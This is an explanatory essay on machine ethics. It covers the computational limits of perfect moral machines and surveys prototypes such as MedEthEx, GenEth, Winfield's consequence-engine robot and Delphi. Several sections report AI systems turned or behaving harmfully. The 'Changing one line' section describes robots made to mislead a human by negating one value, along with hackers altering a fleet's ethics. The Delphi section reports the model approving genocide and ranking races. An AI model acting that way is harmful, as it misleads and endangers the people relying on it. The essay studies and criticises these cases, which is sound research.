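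A robot could also avoid serious wrongs by passing every decision to a nurse, so the hospital would need a second standard for everyday performance. The British driving test combines both kinds of standard. A candidate can pass with up to 15 minor faults but fails for a single serious one. That seems a sensible model for the care robot, although the number of minor faults allowed would be as debatable for robots as it is for drivers.

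Requiring moral perfection would end the argument over which wrongs to allow, but nobody could test for it. The examiner would have to know the right answer in every case, and good nurses disagree about refusals. If two patients need the same nurse at the same moment, any answer may leave at least one of them with a complaint. Allen, Varner and Zinser also questioned whether a computer could work out which act was right before the patient needed an answer, even if people agreed on what makes an act right.

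## Can right action be written down and computed?

Nobody could test whether a care robot was morally perfect, and Allen, Varner and Zinser doubted that one could be. To do the right thing every time, a machine would need a correct account of what makes acts right. It would also have to notice the relevant facts in each case and reach an answer in time to act on it. Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argued that machine ethics can make ethical behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computers and the complexity of the world.

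These obstacles are separate. Unlimited computing speed wouldn't settle whether a patient's autonomy matters more than her health, and a machine with the correct theory of ethics could still misclassify a confused patient as clear-headed.

### Turning a theory into a specification

Moor (2006) counted the lack of a unified ethical theory among the main obstacles to explicit ethical agents. A programmer has to give the machine something definite, even on questions that philosophers can leave open for centuries. If the machine learns from examples instead, whoever chooses the examples still takes sides on those questions.

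A programmer who has chosen consequentialism still has to decide whose welfare counts, how far into the future to look and how to treat risk. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, gives the example of an action with a 20 per cent chance of an outcome worth −2 and an 80 per cent chance of one worth 4. Its expected value is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 4 = 2.8. Suppose that ringing the patient's daughter has these odds and values, because she usually persuades her mother but sometimes starts a quarrel, and that coming back in an hour is certain to be worth 2. A robot that maximises expected value will ring the daughter, while one that chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome will come back in an hour. Both robots are consequentialist, and consequentialism alone doesn't determine which of them is right.

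An engineer might avoid choosing by letting several theories vote. Suppose a deontologist, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist each rank three responses to a refusal:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologist | Accept it | Ask again later | Call the doctor |
| Virtue ethicist | Ask again later | Call the doctor | Accept it |
| Consequentialist | Call the doctor | Accept it | Ask again later |

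Accepting beats asking again by two votes to one, asking again beats calling the doctor, and calling the doctor beats accepting. Whatever the robot does, a majority ranks another option higher. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings always produces a complete ranking and also meets a few modest conditions of fairness. Stenseke cites the theorem as an obstacle to combining people's preferences, and it applies equally to theories. The engineer could give the theories different weights, but would then have to justify the weights.

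A robot could behave in a way that everyone accepts, even though people disagree too much for all of them to call any robot perfect. For example, people who rank "ask again later" last may still not think it seriously wrong.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, sees a more basic problem than disagreement. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in the same situation, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. A specification that matches situations to right actions leaves out both. The argument seems right about some decisions, such as whether a daughter should give up her job to look after her mother, but it is less convincing about the tablets. A hospital wants whichever nurse is on duty to treat a refusal in much the same way, and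 would worry if the answer depended on the nurse's life story.

### Recognising the facts that matter

A computer could follow rules easily if it stored the right response to every situation, because it could look up each answer in a single step. Stenseke points out that this works only if the machine can tell which situation it is in and the stored response is right every time that situation occurs.

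How hard it is to write down right action depends on the job. For a driverless car, "do not harm others" mostly means not hitting anyone. A robot in a classroom could harm a child in many more ways, and many of them, such as praising one pupil too often, don't look like harm. People manage with vague rules partly because someone else can settle unclear cases, as a court does when nobody is sure how a law applies.

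The Golden Rule shows that knowing what people prefer is a separate problem from calculating what to do. Suppose the rule allows a machine to act only in ways that suit everyone's preferences. Stenseke calculates that choosing between two actions, with five preferences for each of eight billion people, would take 80 billion checks. A modern computer could do these in minutes, but someone would first have to find out 40 billion facts about what people prefer.

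Language models are much better than earlier programs at identifying what matters in a written description. If a nurse types that a patient has a high fever and doesn't know what day it is, a chatbot will probably question whether the patient's refusal should stand. A robot at the bedside has to produce that description itself from a camera image and a thermometer reading. Better recognition makes mistakes rarer but, as Brundage argued, can't guarantee their absence.

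### When a calculation takes too long

A machine that has the right moral theory and all the facts may still run out of time. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, usually written *n*. It measures work in steps rather than seconds, because a faster machine finishes sooner but still has to take the same steps.

A problem is tractable if some method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. When *n* doubles, *n*² becomes only four times as large, but 2ⁿ doubles every time *n* goes up by one, so a method that needs 2ⁿ steps soon takes too long to run.

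Some problems seem hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 friendships, which a computer can do almost instantly. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group.

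NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question, though most experts think they are different. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. If P and NP are different, no polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

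A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly, however long the program runs. This is much worse than being NP-hard, because a program can eventually solve many NP-hard problems.

### A billion ways to help one patient

Suppose the care robot can take 30 measures to help a patient who keeps refusing her tablets, such as offering the medicine as a syrup, waiting until after breakfast, turning down the television or ringing her daughter. If the effect of each measure didn't depend on the others, the robot could consider each one once and take all those that help.

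But the effects interact. A visit from her daughter and a visit from the chaplain might each cheer the patient up, but both on the same morning would exhaust her. Stenseke gives the example of a salad bar, where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are each delicious but horrible together. The robot therefore has to compare combinations of measures. Each measure is either in a combination or out of it, so *n* measures give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, excluding the empty one. With 30 measures there are 1,073,741,823, and considering them all at one a second would take 34 years.

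| Possible measures | Combinations | Time at a billion combinations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | Almost none |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | About a second |
| 50 | About 1.1 million billion | 13 days |
| 60 | About 1.2 billion billion | Nearly 37 years |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | About 40 trillion years |

Stenseke's paper mistakenly gives 37 billion years for 60 ingredients at this speed. A fast computer can handle 30 measures if it can judge each combination almost instantly. But if the robot has to simulate how the patient would react to each combination, it might again judge only one a second.

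Order matters too, since ringing the daughter before asking the patient is different from ringing her afterwards. Counting order raises the number of plans from 15 to 64 with four measures, and from about a billion to about 7 × 10³² with 30. But if the robot takes at most two of the 30 measures and ignores their order, it has only 465 plans to compare.

All this takes the outcome of each plan as given. In practice the robot has to predict outcomes, and Stenseke collects results showing that this is also hard. One standard method represents causes and effects as a network of probabilities. Computing the exact probability of an event in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it well. The robot also has to divide its attention. Stenseke imagines a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may be getting into mischief. A ward at night poses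 the same problem. Even finding a near-optimal plan is intractable in the general form of this problem.

### Rules, agreements and learning

Stenseke finds similar problems in both of the other families of ethical theory. The table gives some of the results, including easy cases.

| Theory | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Choose the best single action when the effects are known | Tractable |
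| Consequentialism | Choose the best combination of any size | 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to compare |
| Consequentialism | Find the best policy for an unlimited future when some facts are hidden | Undecidable |
| Deontology | Look up a stored rule | One step |
| Deontology | Find the stable pattern of behaviour that is best for everyone together | NP-hard |
| Deontology | Check whether statements in one logic of agency and obligation can be true together | Undecidable |
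| Virtue ethics | Learn good behaviour with no assumptions about what the world is like | No limit on the examples needed |

Many people think deontology is easier to compute than consequentialism, and Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues that supports this view. They found that checking whether a plan is permissible takes a number of steps proportional to the plan's length under one form of deontology, but is intractable under utilitarianism. Deontology loses this advantage if the machine has to justify its rules as well as follow them. A rule that everyone could accept has to account for how others will behave, which leads to hard problems in game theory. Formal languages for obligations and permissions involve a similar trade-off. Reasoning in the more expressive ones is usually intractable, while at least one is tractable because it can express much less.

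For virtue ethics, Stenseke concentrates on learning, since people are supposed to become virtuous through experience. The main obstacle is the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose the robot tries to predict whether each of three patients will want it to ask again. There are eight possible patterns of yes and no. Whatever method the robot uses, it will make no mistakes in one pattern, one mistake in three patterns, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight patterns are equally likely, every method, including tossing a coin, is wrong half the time on average.

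But real patients are more predictable than that. Someone who refused a tablet yesterday because it made her dizzy will probably refuse it today, and a robot that predicts this will do better than one that guesses at random. Stenseke accepts that it may be unfair to single out moral machines for a problem that affects all learning from experience. The theorems show that any learner, whether a student nurse or a robot, needs some assumptions about the world.

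### What the impossibility result assumes

Stenseke concludes from results like these that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The results support this conclusion well for a machine that must find, in a reasonable time, the best answer to every problem that could arise under a theory, but they are much less informative about a machine with a particular job.

Most of the results describe the worst case. A problem is intractable if no fast method solves all its cases, including ones that never arise in practice. Most pairs of measures on a ward probably don't interact, and if so, a program can skip nearly all the combinations. Stenseke recognises this, and notes that intractability hardly matters when the number of options is sure to stay small.

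The results also mostly assume that only the exact best answer will do. Stenseke defends this by arguing that anyone who accepts an approximate answer has to say how close is close enough, which may vary from case to case. That is true, but the need to debate how close is close enough doesn't justify requiring the exact best answer.

Many moral theories don't require an agent to choose the best action. On most versions of deontology, an agent does nothing wrong by choosing any permissible action, even if a better one exists. If the wrongs that matter belong to single actions, such as lying to the patient or forcing her mouth open, the robot can avoid ever doing wrong by checking its 30 measures one at a time. This kind of perfection is easy to compute once the robot has the facts, but it may be worth very little, because a robot that did nothing all day might achieve it too.

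Even consequentialists don't have to make a robot compare every plan. Stenseke notes that Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for judging acts, not a procedure for choosing them. A robot that follows a simple rule of thumb may do the best thing without working out that it is best.

### After October 2026

Stenseke's results about NP-hard problems assume that P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. People often also make the stronger assumption that the hardest problems in NP take exponential time. One precise version is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for *n* true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least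 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-written proofs that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that an NP-hard problem takes exponential time. NP-hardness never implied this, but the hypothesis had given people a reason to expect it in many cases.

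The change does little for the care robot. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow explains that OpenAI's algorithm works for 3-SAT and its close relatives but not for NP problems in general. It gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem Stenseke uses to classify the salad problem. Subset Sum asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The algorithm won't speed up 3-SAT in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

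The count of 2ⁿ − 1 combinations doesn't depend on any of these conjectures. Suppose the robot can learn a combination's value only by querying a predictor, and that value could be anything. After the robot has tried every combination but one, the last might still be the best, whatever the robot has learned about the others. A method that is always right must therefore try them all, even if P equals NP.

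When a problem is written out, a program can use its structure to avoid checking every possibility. The best methods for Subset Sum take roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, which for 30 numbers is about 33,000, compared with about a billion for exhaustive search. Researchers can easily underestimate what such programs might do. When a journal article claimed to prove that SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, requires exhaustive search, Allender and Williams (2026) replied in *Comment on "SAT requires exhaustive search"* that the proof rested on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

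Programs that solve SAT problems already work well on many cases of practical interest, and Fortnow thinks they could continue to do so even if P and NP are different. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that people are running out of real-world problems that would require P = NP. So the hospital needs to know what kind of problems its robot faces. If the robot's knowledge of patients consists of separate effects and a few known interactions, it may find excellent plans quickly. If patients follow no common pattern, it will have to guess, however good its algorithms are.

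### Turing's halting problem

According to a 2024 argument, explicit ethical agents that learn their principles from the bottom up, by generalising from examples, can't reason morally as people do and aren't moral agents. The argument relies on undecidability. It treats moral problems as questions for an algorithm, and no method can predict, for every computation, whether it will finish. A military drone, for example, might never reach a decision.

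The theorem behind it is sound. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a predictor could do this. An engineer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then runs forever if the forecast is that it will stop, and stops if the forecast is that it will run forever. The predictor would be wrong about this program either way, so no predictor can always be right.

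However, the theorem is about all programs together, and many individual programs certainly stop. A robot that checks 1,073,741,823 combinations one by one will stop when it reaches the end of the list. If a program is less predictable, an engineer can add a timer, so that after two minutes the robot stops deliberating and calls a nurse. The theorem also applies to language models, but it hardly affects them because they do a limited amount of work for each word and their operators can limit the number of words.

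A timer guarantees that the robot will make a decision, but the decision may be bad. Deciding badly under time pressure is a common failing, and it doesn't show that the robot is incapable of acting morally.

Undecidability does matter to inspectors. Stenseke cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about whether a program stops to almost everything else about what programs do. It follows that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will obey a given moral rule. Inspectors can still verify particular programs, especially those written to be inspected, as Arnold and Scheutz recommend.

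The argument also works only if people differ from machines in this respect. Perhaps human thought isn't computation, in which case Turing's theorem doesn't apply to it. Even so, nurses get stuck on hard decisions and run out of time. Nobody can guarantee that a particular nurse will reach the right answer, or any answer, in every case she might face, so if moral agency required such a guarantee, there would be no moral agents.

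### What "good enough" could mean

People face the other limits too. Nurses don't compare a billion combinations, and philosophers commonly hold that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. Stenseke suggests that complexity results might help show what a moral theory can reasonably require of an agent that follows it.

This reply excuses the robot from perfection, but it doesn't justify holding the robot to the same standard as the nurse. A robot that can check a billion combinations in a second has less excuse for missing a good one. The hospital also partly chooses the robot's limits, because it can pay for more computing power or give the robot fewer patients. Whether a machine's behavior is "good enough" therefore depends on what the machine could have done, so the threshold will change as computers improve.

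Computer scientists often settle for a method that guarantees a fixed share of the best possible value. Suppose the robot's plans are always at least half as good as the best one. That guarantee is acceptable if the best plan would have given a patient a slightly more pleasant evening, but terrible if it would have relieved the pain of 100 patients, because the robot's plan might leave 50 of them in pain. The hospital therefore still has to choose among standards such as matching the average nurse or committing no serious wrongs.

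Taking time to deliberate can also do harm. When a patient has chest pains, a decent plan now is better than an excellent one in ten minutes, whereas a decision about a refused vitamin pill can wait. A sensible robot would stop looking for a better plan once the expected improvement no longer justified the delay. But it can only estimate that improvement, and it may be wrong.

The hospital could at least measure how much worse the robot's shortcuts make its plans. With ten possible measures there are only 1,023 combinations, few enough for the robot to try them all in a simulation. Engineers could compare the best combination with the plan the robot would have chosen in a hurry. If the hurried plan was nearly always close to the best, they would have some reason to trust the shortcuts with 30 measures, though interactions among many measures might appear only in the larger problem.

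Such a comparison takes the robot's values and its beliefs about the patient as given, but on a ward, errors in those may well cause more harm than slow calculation. A faster computer would still have wrongly judged the feverish patient to be of sound mind and let her refuse her heart medicine.

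## Machines built to act ethically

Engineers have built dozens of machines that make some kind of moral decision, without waiting for philosophers to agree on how well a machine must behave. Most of these machines are laboratory prototypes that handle only a few situations.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 of these machines and sorts them by a scheme that Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in 2005. In a top-down design, people translate principles they already hold into a program. A care robot, for example, might have a rule to report any missed heart medicine within an hour. Such a robot is fairly predictable, but the translation can lose or distort the principle's meaning. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples, such as thousands of past refusals labelled with the right response. Nobody has to state a principle, but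 the machine may learn a bad one. If the nurses in the examples gave way to men and argued with women, the robot might learn to do the same. A hybrid design combines the two. For instance, people might choose which considerations matter, while the machine learns from cases how to weigh them.

Most of the 48 machines were top-down, and slightly under a quarter were hybrids. None relied on virtue ethics alone, probably because virtues describe a character, and a programmer needs something that specifies which actions to take.

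### Scoring a refusal

The Andersons and Chris Armen began with the theory that looked easiest to compute. In their program Jeremy, named after Jeremy Bentham, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant each action would be for each person it affects, and how likely that is. The program scores the pleasure or displeasure from −2 to 2, multiplies each score by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 for likelihood, and adds up the results for each action.

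Suppose the patient has refused her tablet. Asking again is very likely to annoy her somewhat (−1 × 0.8) and somewhat likely to please her anxious daughter very much (2 × 0.5), for a total of 0.2. Accepting the refusal has the opposite effects and scores −0.2. Jeremy would recommend asking again, because the daughter's relief outweighs the patient's annoyance. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, gave up on the theory for this sort of reason, since it can allow people to violate someone's rights whenever the total is higher.

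Their next program, MedEthEx, was an adviser for health workers. It deals with one dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker must accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores each action on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Scores range from −2 for a serious violation of the duty to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the health worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if ignorance, pressure, pain or irrational fear has affected it.

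The team trained the program on four cases, with verdicts that drew on published work in medical ethics and the views of the project's ethicist. Each set of scores in the table lists harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| Why the patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
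| Long-held religious beliefs forbid an antibiotic that would save his life | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| He has heard false rumours about a drug that only eases symptoms | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| He has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer, and chemotherapy would give him a few more months | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Depression makes him refuse simple surgery on a disfiguring growth | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

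The program then looked for a rule that gave the right verdict in all four cases and never gave the reverse verdict. It used inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. According to the rule it found, one action is better than another if it meets any of these conditions:

1. It scores at least 3 more on autonomy.
2. It scores no more than 1 less on harm, 3 less on benefit and 1 less on autonomy.
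3. It scores at least 1 more on harm and no more than 2 less on autonomy.
4. It scores at least 3 more on benefit and no more than 2 less on autonomy.

A health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or sacrifice a large benefit.

The care robot could use this rule when the patient refuses her heart tablet because a neighbour has wrongly told her that it causes blindness. Missing the tablet would do her some harm. Asking again scores +1, 0, −1, and accepting her refusal scores −1, 0, +1. Subtracting the scores for accepting from those for asking again gives +2, 0, −2, which meets the third condition. The reverse subtraction gives −2, 0, +2, which meets none of the conditions, so the robot should ask again.

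Now suppose she understands what the tablet does and has decided that the dizziness isn't worth it. Accepting her refusal now scores +2 on autonomy, so the difference in its favour is −2, 0, +3, which meets the first condition. The robot should accept her refusal even if missing the tablet would probably kill her. A single point on the autonomy score has reversed the answer and made the amount of harm irrelevant. That may well be the right view of autonomy, but whoever enters the score has already made the hardest judgement in the case. The program doesn't cover the feverish patient who is too confused to decide, because it assumes that the patient is competent.

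#### How much the program learned

The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, since there are three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The rule is to accept the refusal in all nine cases where it is fully autonomous. In the other nine, the rule is to accept it in the two where no harm and at most a small benefit are at stake, and to challenge it in the remaining seven. Four examples were enough to settle the other 14 cases, but the problem is so small that all 18 answers would fit on a single card.

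No simple weighting of the duties could have produced these verdicts. Suppose each duty had a fixed positive weight and the better action was the one with the higher weighted total. In the antibiotic case, three times the weight of autonomy would have to exceed four times the combined weight of harm and benefit, so the combined weight would have to be less than three-quarters of the weight of autonomy. In the cancer case, it would have to be more than the weight of autonomy, and no weights meet both requirements.

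This depends partly on the scale, though. If a fully autonomous decision scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1 for autonomy, 0.7 for benefit and 1.2 for harm would give the right answer in all 18 cases. People chose both the numbers and the method for combining them, and whether a method works depends partly on the numbers.

### From an adviser to a robot

MedEthEx could learn how to balance duties, but people had to tell it what the duties were. GenEth, a later program, also builds up the list of duties in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter morally, and says which of two actions is better (Anderson and Anderson, 2014, *GenEth*). If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale. For example,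 an ethicist might want a robot to accept one patient's refusal but challenge another's with the same scores, and then realise that only the second patient was in pain.

The program begins with a rule so loose that every action counts as better than every other. It then raises the minimum scores until the rule allows no wrong verdicts. If this also excludes a right verdict, the program adds an alternative condition that allows it.

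One example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the car shouldn't interfere. The two possible actions differ only in how much they respect the driver's autonomy, so the program learns a rule about autonomy alone. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist says the car should take over. The program then adds an alternative condition, so that an action can also be better because it keeps the car in its lane. After six cases, the rule also covers collisions, speeding and danger to people, and it lets a driver speed to a hospital.

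In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson consider whether a care robot should notify an overseer when a patient refuses medicine. Their example uses two duties, preventing harm and respecting autonomy. Notifying scores +1 on preventing harm and −1 on autonomy, and not notifying scores −1 and +1. If preventing harm matters more in this case, notifying is preferable, and subtracting the scores for not notifying from its scores gives +2 on preventing harm and −2 on autonomy. The full rule also considers the medicine's benefit.

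They put such a rule into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to decide what to do. The scores change over time. According to Moral Machines' *Machine Ethics in Scientific American* (2010), the robot issues a reminder when its rule favors reminding over not reminding, and it notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

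Later versions chose among more actions. Slides from the Andersons' work, hosted by Internet2 (2017), show how an eldercare robot scored six actions at one moment. The table omits three of the robot's seven duties (preventing harm, lack of interaction and immobility) because every action scored zero on all three.

| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
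| Charge its battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The robot reminded the patient. Charging, reminding and looking for a task all total −1, so adding up the scores couldn't decide between them. The learned rule broke the tie by putting a commitment ahead of a charged battery and a chance to be useful. An engineer can see why the robot did this and trace each part of the rule to the cases that produced it, which is the kind of inspection Arnold and Scheutz wanted. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, report using the approach both in simulation and on a real robot.

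The most impressive examples in this literature are imaginary. One is ETHEL, a robot that makes rounds of an assisted living facility, fetches a book, and reports a resident who keeps ignoring his reminders. The Andersons' article in Scientific American describes a scenario, which it calls theoretical, in which a robot gives the television remote to one resident because the other chose the programme yesterday.

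### Five ethicists and 28 questions

To test GenEth, the Andersons used what they called an ethical Turing test. Ethicists answer questions about what to do in various dilemmas, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs. Unlike in Turing's original test, nobody talks to the machine or tries to identify it. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

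Five ethicists each answered 28 questions, and 123 of their 140 answers, about 88 per cent, agreed with the program's. On each question, at least three of the five agreed with the program, and on 17 questions all five did.

This is a better test than most prototypes have had, but the figure overstates how well the program did. One of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the agreement falls to 95 answers out of 112, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had trained on. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the trainers' opinions, but not that the program can handle a new case. GenEth's dilemmas have two possible actions, so random answers would have matched the ethicists' about half the time.

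Anderson and Anderson expected to improve the result by rewording the questions to bring out the ethically relevant features more clearly. That might remove misunderstandings, but it would also do part of the ethicists' work for them, since part of what makes a case hard is noticing which features matter. If a question stated that the patient's refusal was not fully autonomous and that she would come to harm, most ethicists would probably agree with the program, but with a real patient someone would have to work those facts out.

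The ethicists disagreed with the program most about refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built to handle. The Andersons treat this as less important because they think people are less likely to use an autonomous machine for something so sensitive. Under their policy of keeping machines out of areas where ethicists disagree, the robot could remind a patient but perhaps not decide how hard to press her.

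### A robot that predicts harm

Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot that chooses its actions using a simulation of itself and its surroundings, rather than a learned principle. The simulation, which they call a consequence engine, predicts what will happen if the robot stands still, goes straight on or turns either way. If a nearby human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that leaves the human least unsafe, even at some risk to itself. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu argue that robots will need to be more than safe for people to trust them.

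In the experiments described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014), a second robot stood in for the human, and the danger was a virtual hole in the floor that this robot couldn't detect. When the ethical robot predicted that the other was about to fall in, it left its own route and moved into the other robot's path. In every trial, the other robot swerved to avoid a collision and so missed the hole.

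The researchers then added a third robot that was also heading for the hole. They gave the ethical robot no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. They ran the experiment 33 times:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Saved both | 3 |
| Saved one | 16 |
| Saved neither | 14 |

In the 14 failures, the robot had time to save one of the two. But it started towards the first, detected the second, turned towards that one instead, and lost so much time that both fell in. Over all the runs it saved 22 robots out of 66. If it had picked one at random and stuck with it, it would probably have saved at least 33.

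The problem was how the robot decided, not what it valued. Its rule compared the outcomes afresh at each moment and ignored what it had already started to do, so small changes in position kept reversing the choice. If two patients called at once, a care robot could likewise keep turning round in the corridor. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov had already described a remedy in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot that faces two equal harms chooses between them at random and then doesn't hesitate. In the discussion with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson similarly suggests that if two duties are very closely matched when time runs out, the machine can choose either.

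Both remedies are easy to program, but nobody would have known that this robot needed one without running it, because the rule "choose the least unsafe outcome for the human" looks complete on paper. This is an advantage of building machines over describing them.

Winfield doesn't say that the robot is ethical in any sense an ethicist might accept. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes it, with suitable modesty, as able to attend to one kind of moral consideration, consequences. The consequences it considered were very simple, since the only harm in its world was falling into a hole. It would protect a patient from a fall, but would have no reason to leave her alone if she wanted to walk to the window without help.

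### Changing one line

Protecting someone requires knowing what would hurt them, and a robot could use the same knowledge to do harm. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes an experiment based on this worry. Two Nao robots, one standing in for a human, played a version of the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. The "human" had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which would bring a reward, while its robot assistant knew the answer.

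The assistant had five options: do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. It used the human's direction of movement to work out which button the human was heading for, predicted the result of each option, and scored how desirable that result was.

| Version | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
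| Competitive | Goes there itself and gets in the way | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The three versions differed only in the line of code that calculated how desirable an outcome was. The researchers made the ethical robot aggressive just by putting a minus sign in front of the outcome's value for the human. The robot could then use everything that had made it a good helper, including the human's willingness to follow its advice, to do harm.

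Vanderelst and Winfield rightly say that this is hardly surprising. More controversially, they conclude from it that there are serious doubts about whether anyone should put ethical decision-making into real robots where safety is critical. A dishonest manufacturer could build in subtle bad behaviour, a user could choose dangerous settings, or a hacker could change the ethics of a whole fleet of cars. Encryption and checks against a secure server would help but might not stop a determined attacker.

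The experiment shows that the change is easy for someone who already has access to the code. It doesn't compare the ethical robot with one that has no explicit ethics, so it can't show that ethics makes a robot more dangerous. A hacker could also make a plain medicine dispenser release ten tablets instead of one. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that machines without explicit ethics are harder to turn into weapons, because a few rules control an ethical robot's behaviour. That seems plausible for their robot. But a useful care robot has to predict what patients will do and know which medicines are dangerous, whether or not it has any ethics. Leaving out the ethics would remove the line of code that an attacker could reverse, but it would also remove the robot's reason not to do harm.

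The finding is a stronger argument for securing artificial moral agents than for not building them. A hospital that used such a robot would also need to repeat its inspection whenever the code changed, because a robot that passed in March could behave in the opposite way after an update in April.

### Learning from 1.7 million judgements

In early 2021 Michael Anderson doubted that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, had much to offer machine ethics, because it needs a lot of data and very little is available for ethics. That October, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements.

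They took the examples from existing collections, in which paid workers had judged short descriptions of everyday situations, many of them from advice columns and internet forums. When a user typed in a situation, Delphi produced a brief verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". Its verdicts were often sensitive to details. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save one's child as okay, and killing a bear to please one's child as wrong.

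In the first version of the team's paper, people who checked Delphi's judgements accepted up to 92.1 per cent of them. They accepted only 52.3 per cent from GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose model, when it was given no examples. Training on moral judgements helped, but the 92.1 per cent figure measures agreement with people in situations like those in the training data.

The team also put Delphi on a public website, where users soon found that it approved of committing genocide if doing so made everybody happy. It judged that being a white man was more morally acceptable than being a black woman.

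These two errors probably have different causes. Hardly anyone who labelled the data can have favoured genocide. More likely, Delphi had learned that phrases like "makes everybody happy" usually go with approval, and gave this one too much weight. A better learner would avoid that mistake. The judgement about race is more worrying because a better learner might make it more consistently. Prejudice is common in the text from which the underlying model first learned language, and may have affected the labelled judgements too. A machine that learns to predict what people write will learn their prejudices as well as their decency unless somebody identifies the prejudices and corrects for them.

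This illustrates Allen, Varner and Zinser's argument that a machine that faithfully imitates people will inherit their faults. Delphi had one advantage over a machine that copies behaviour, because it learned from people's judgements, and people usually disapprove of lying even if they lie themselves. But people's judgements have faults too. Susan Leigh Anderson, who has long objected to modelling machines on human values, warns in the discussion with Anderson and colleagues that such machines could embody human failings like favouring one's own group.

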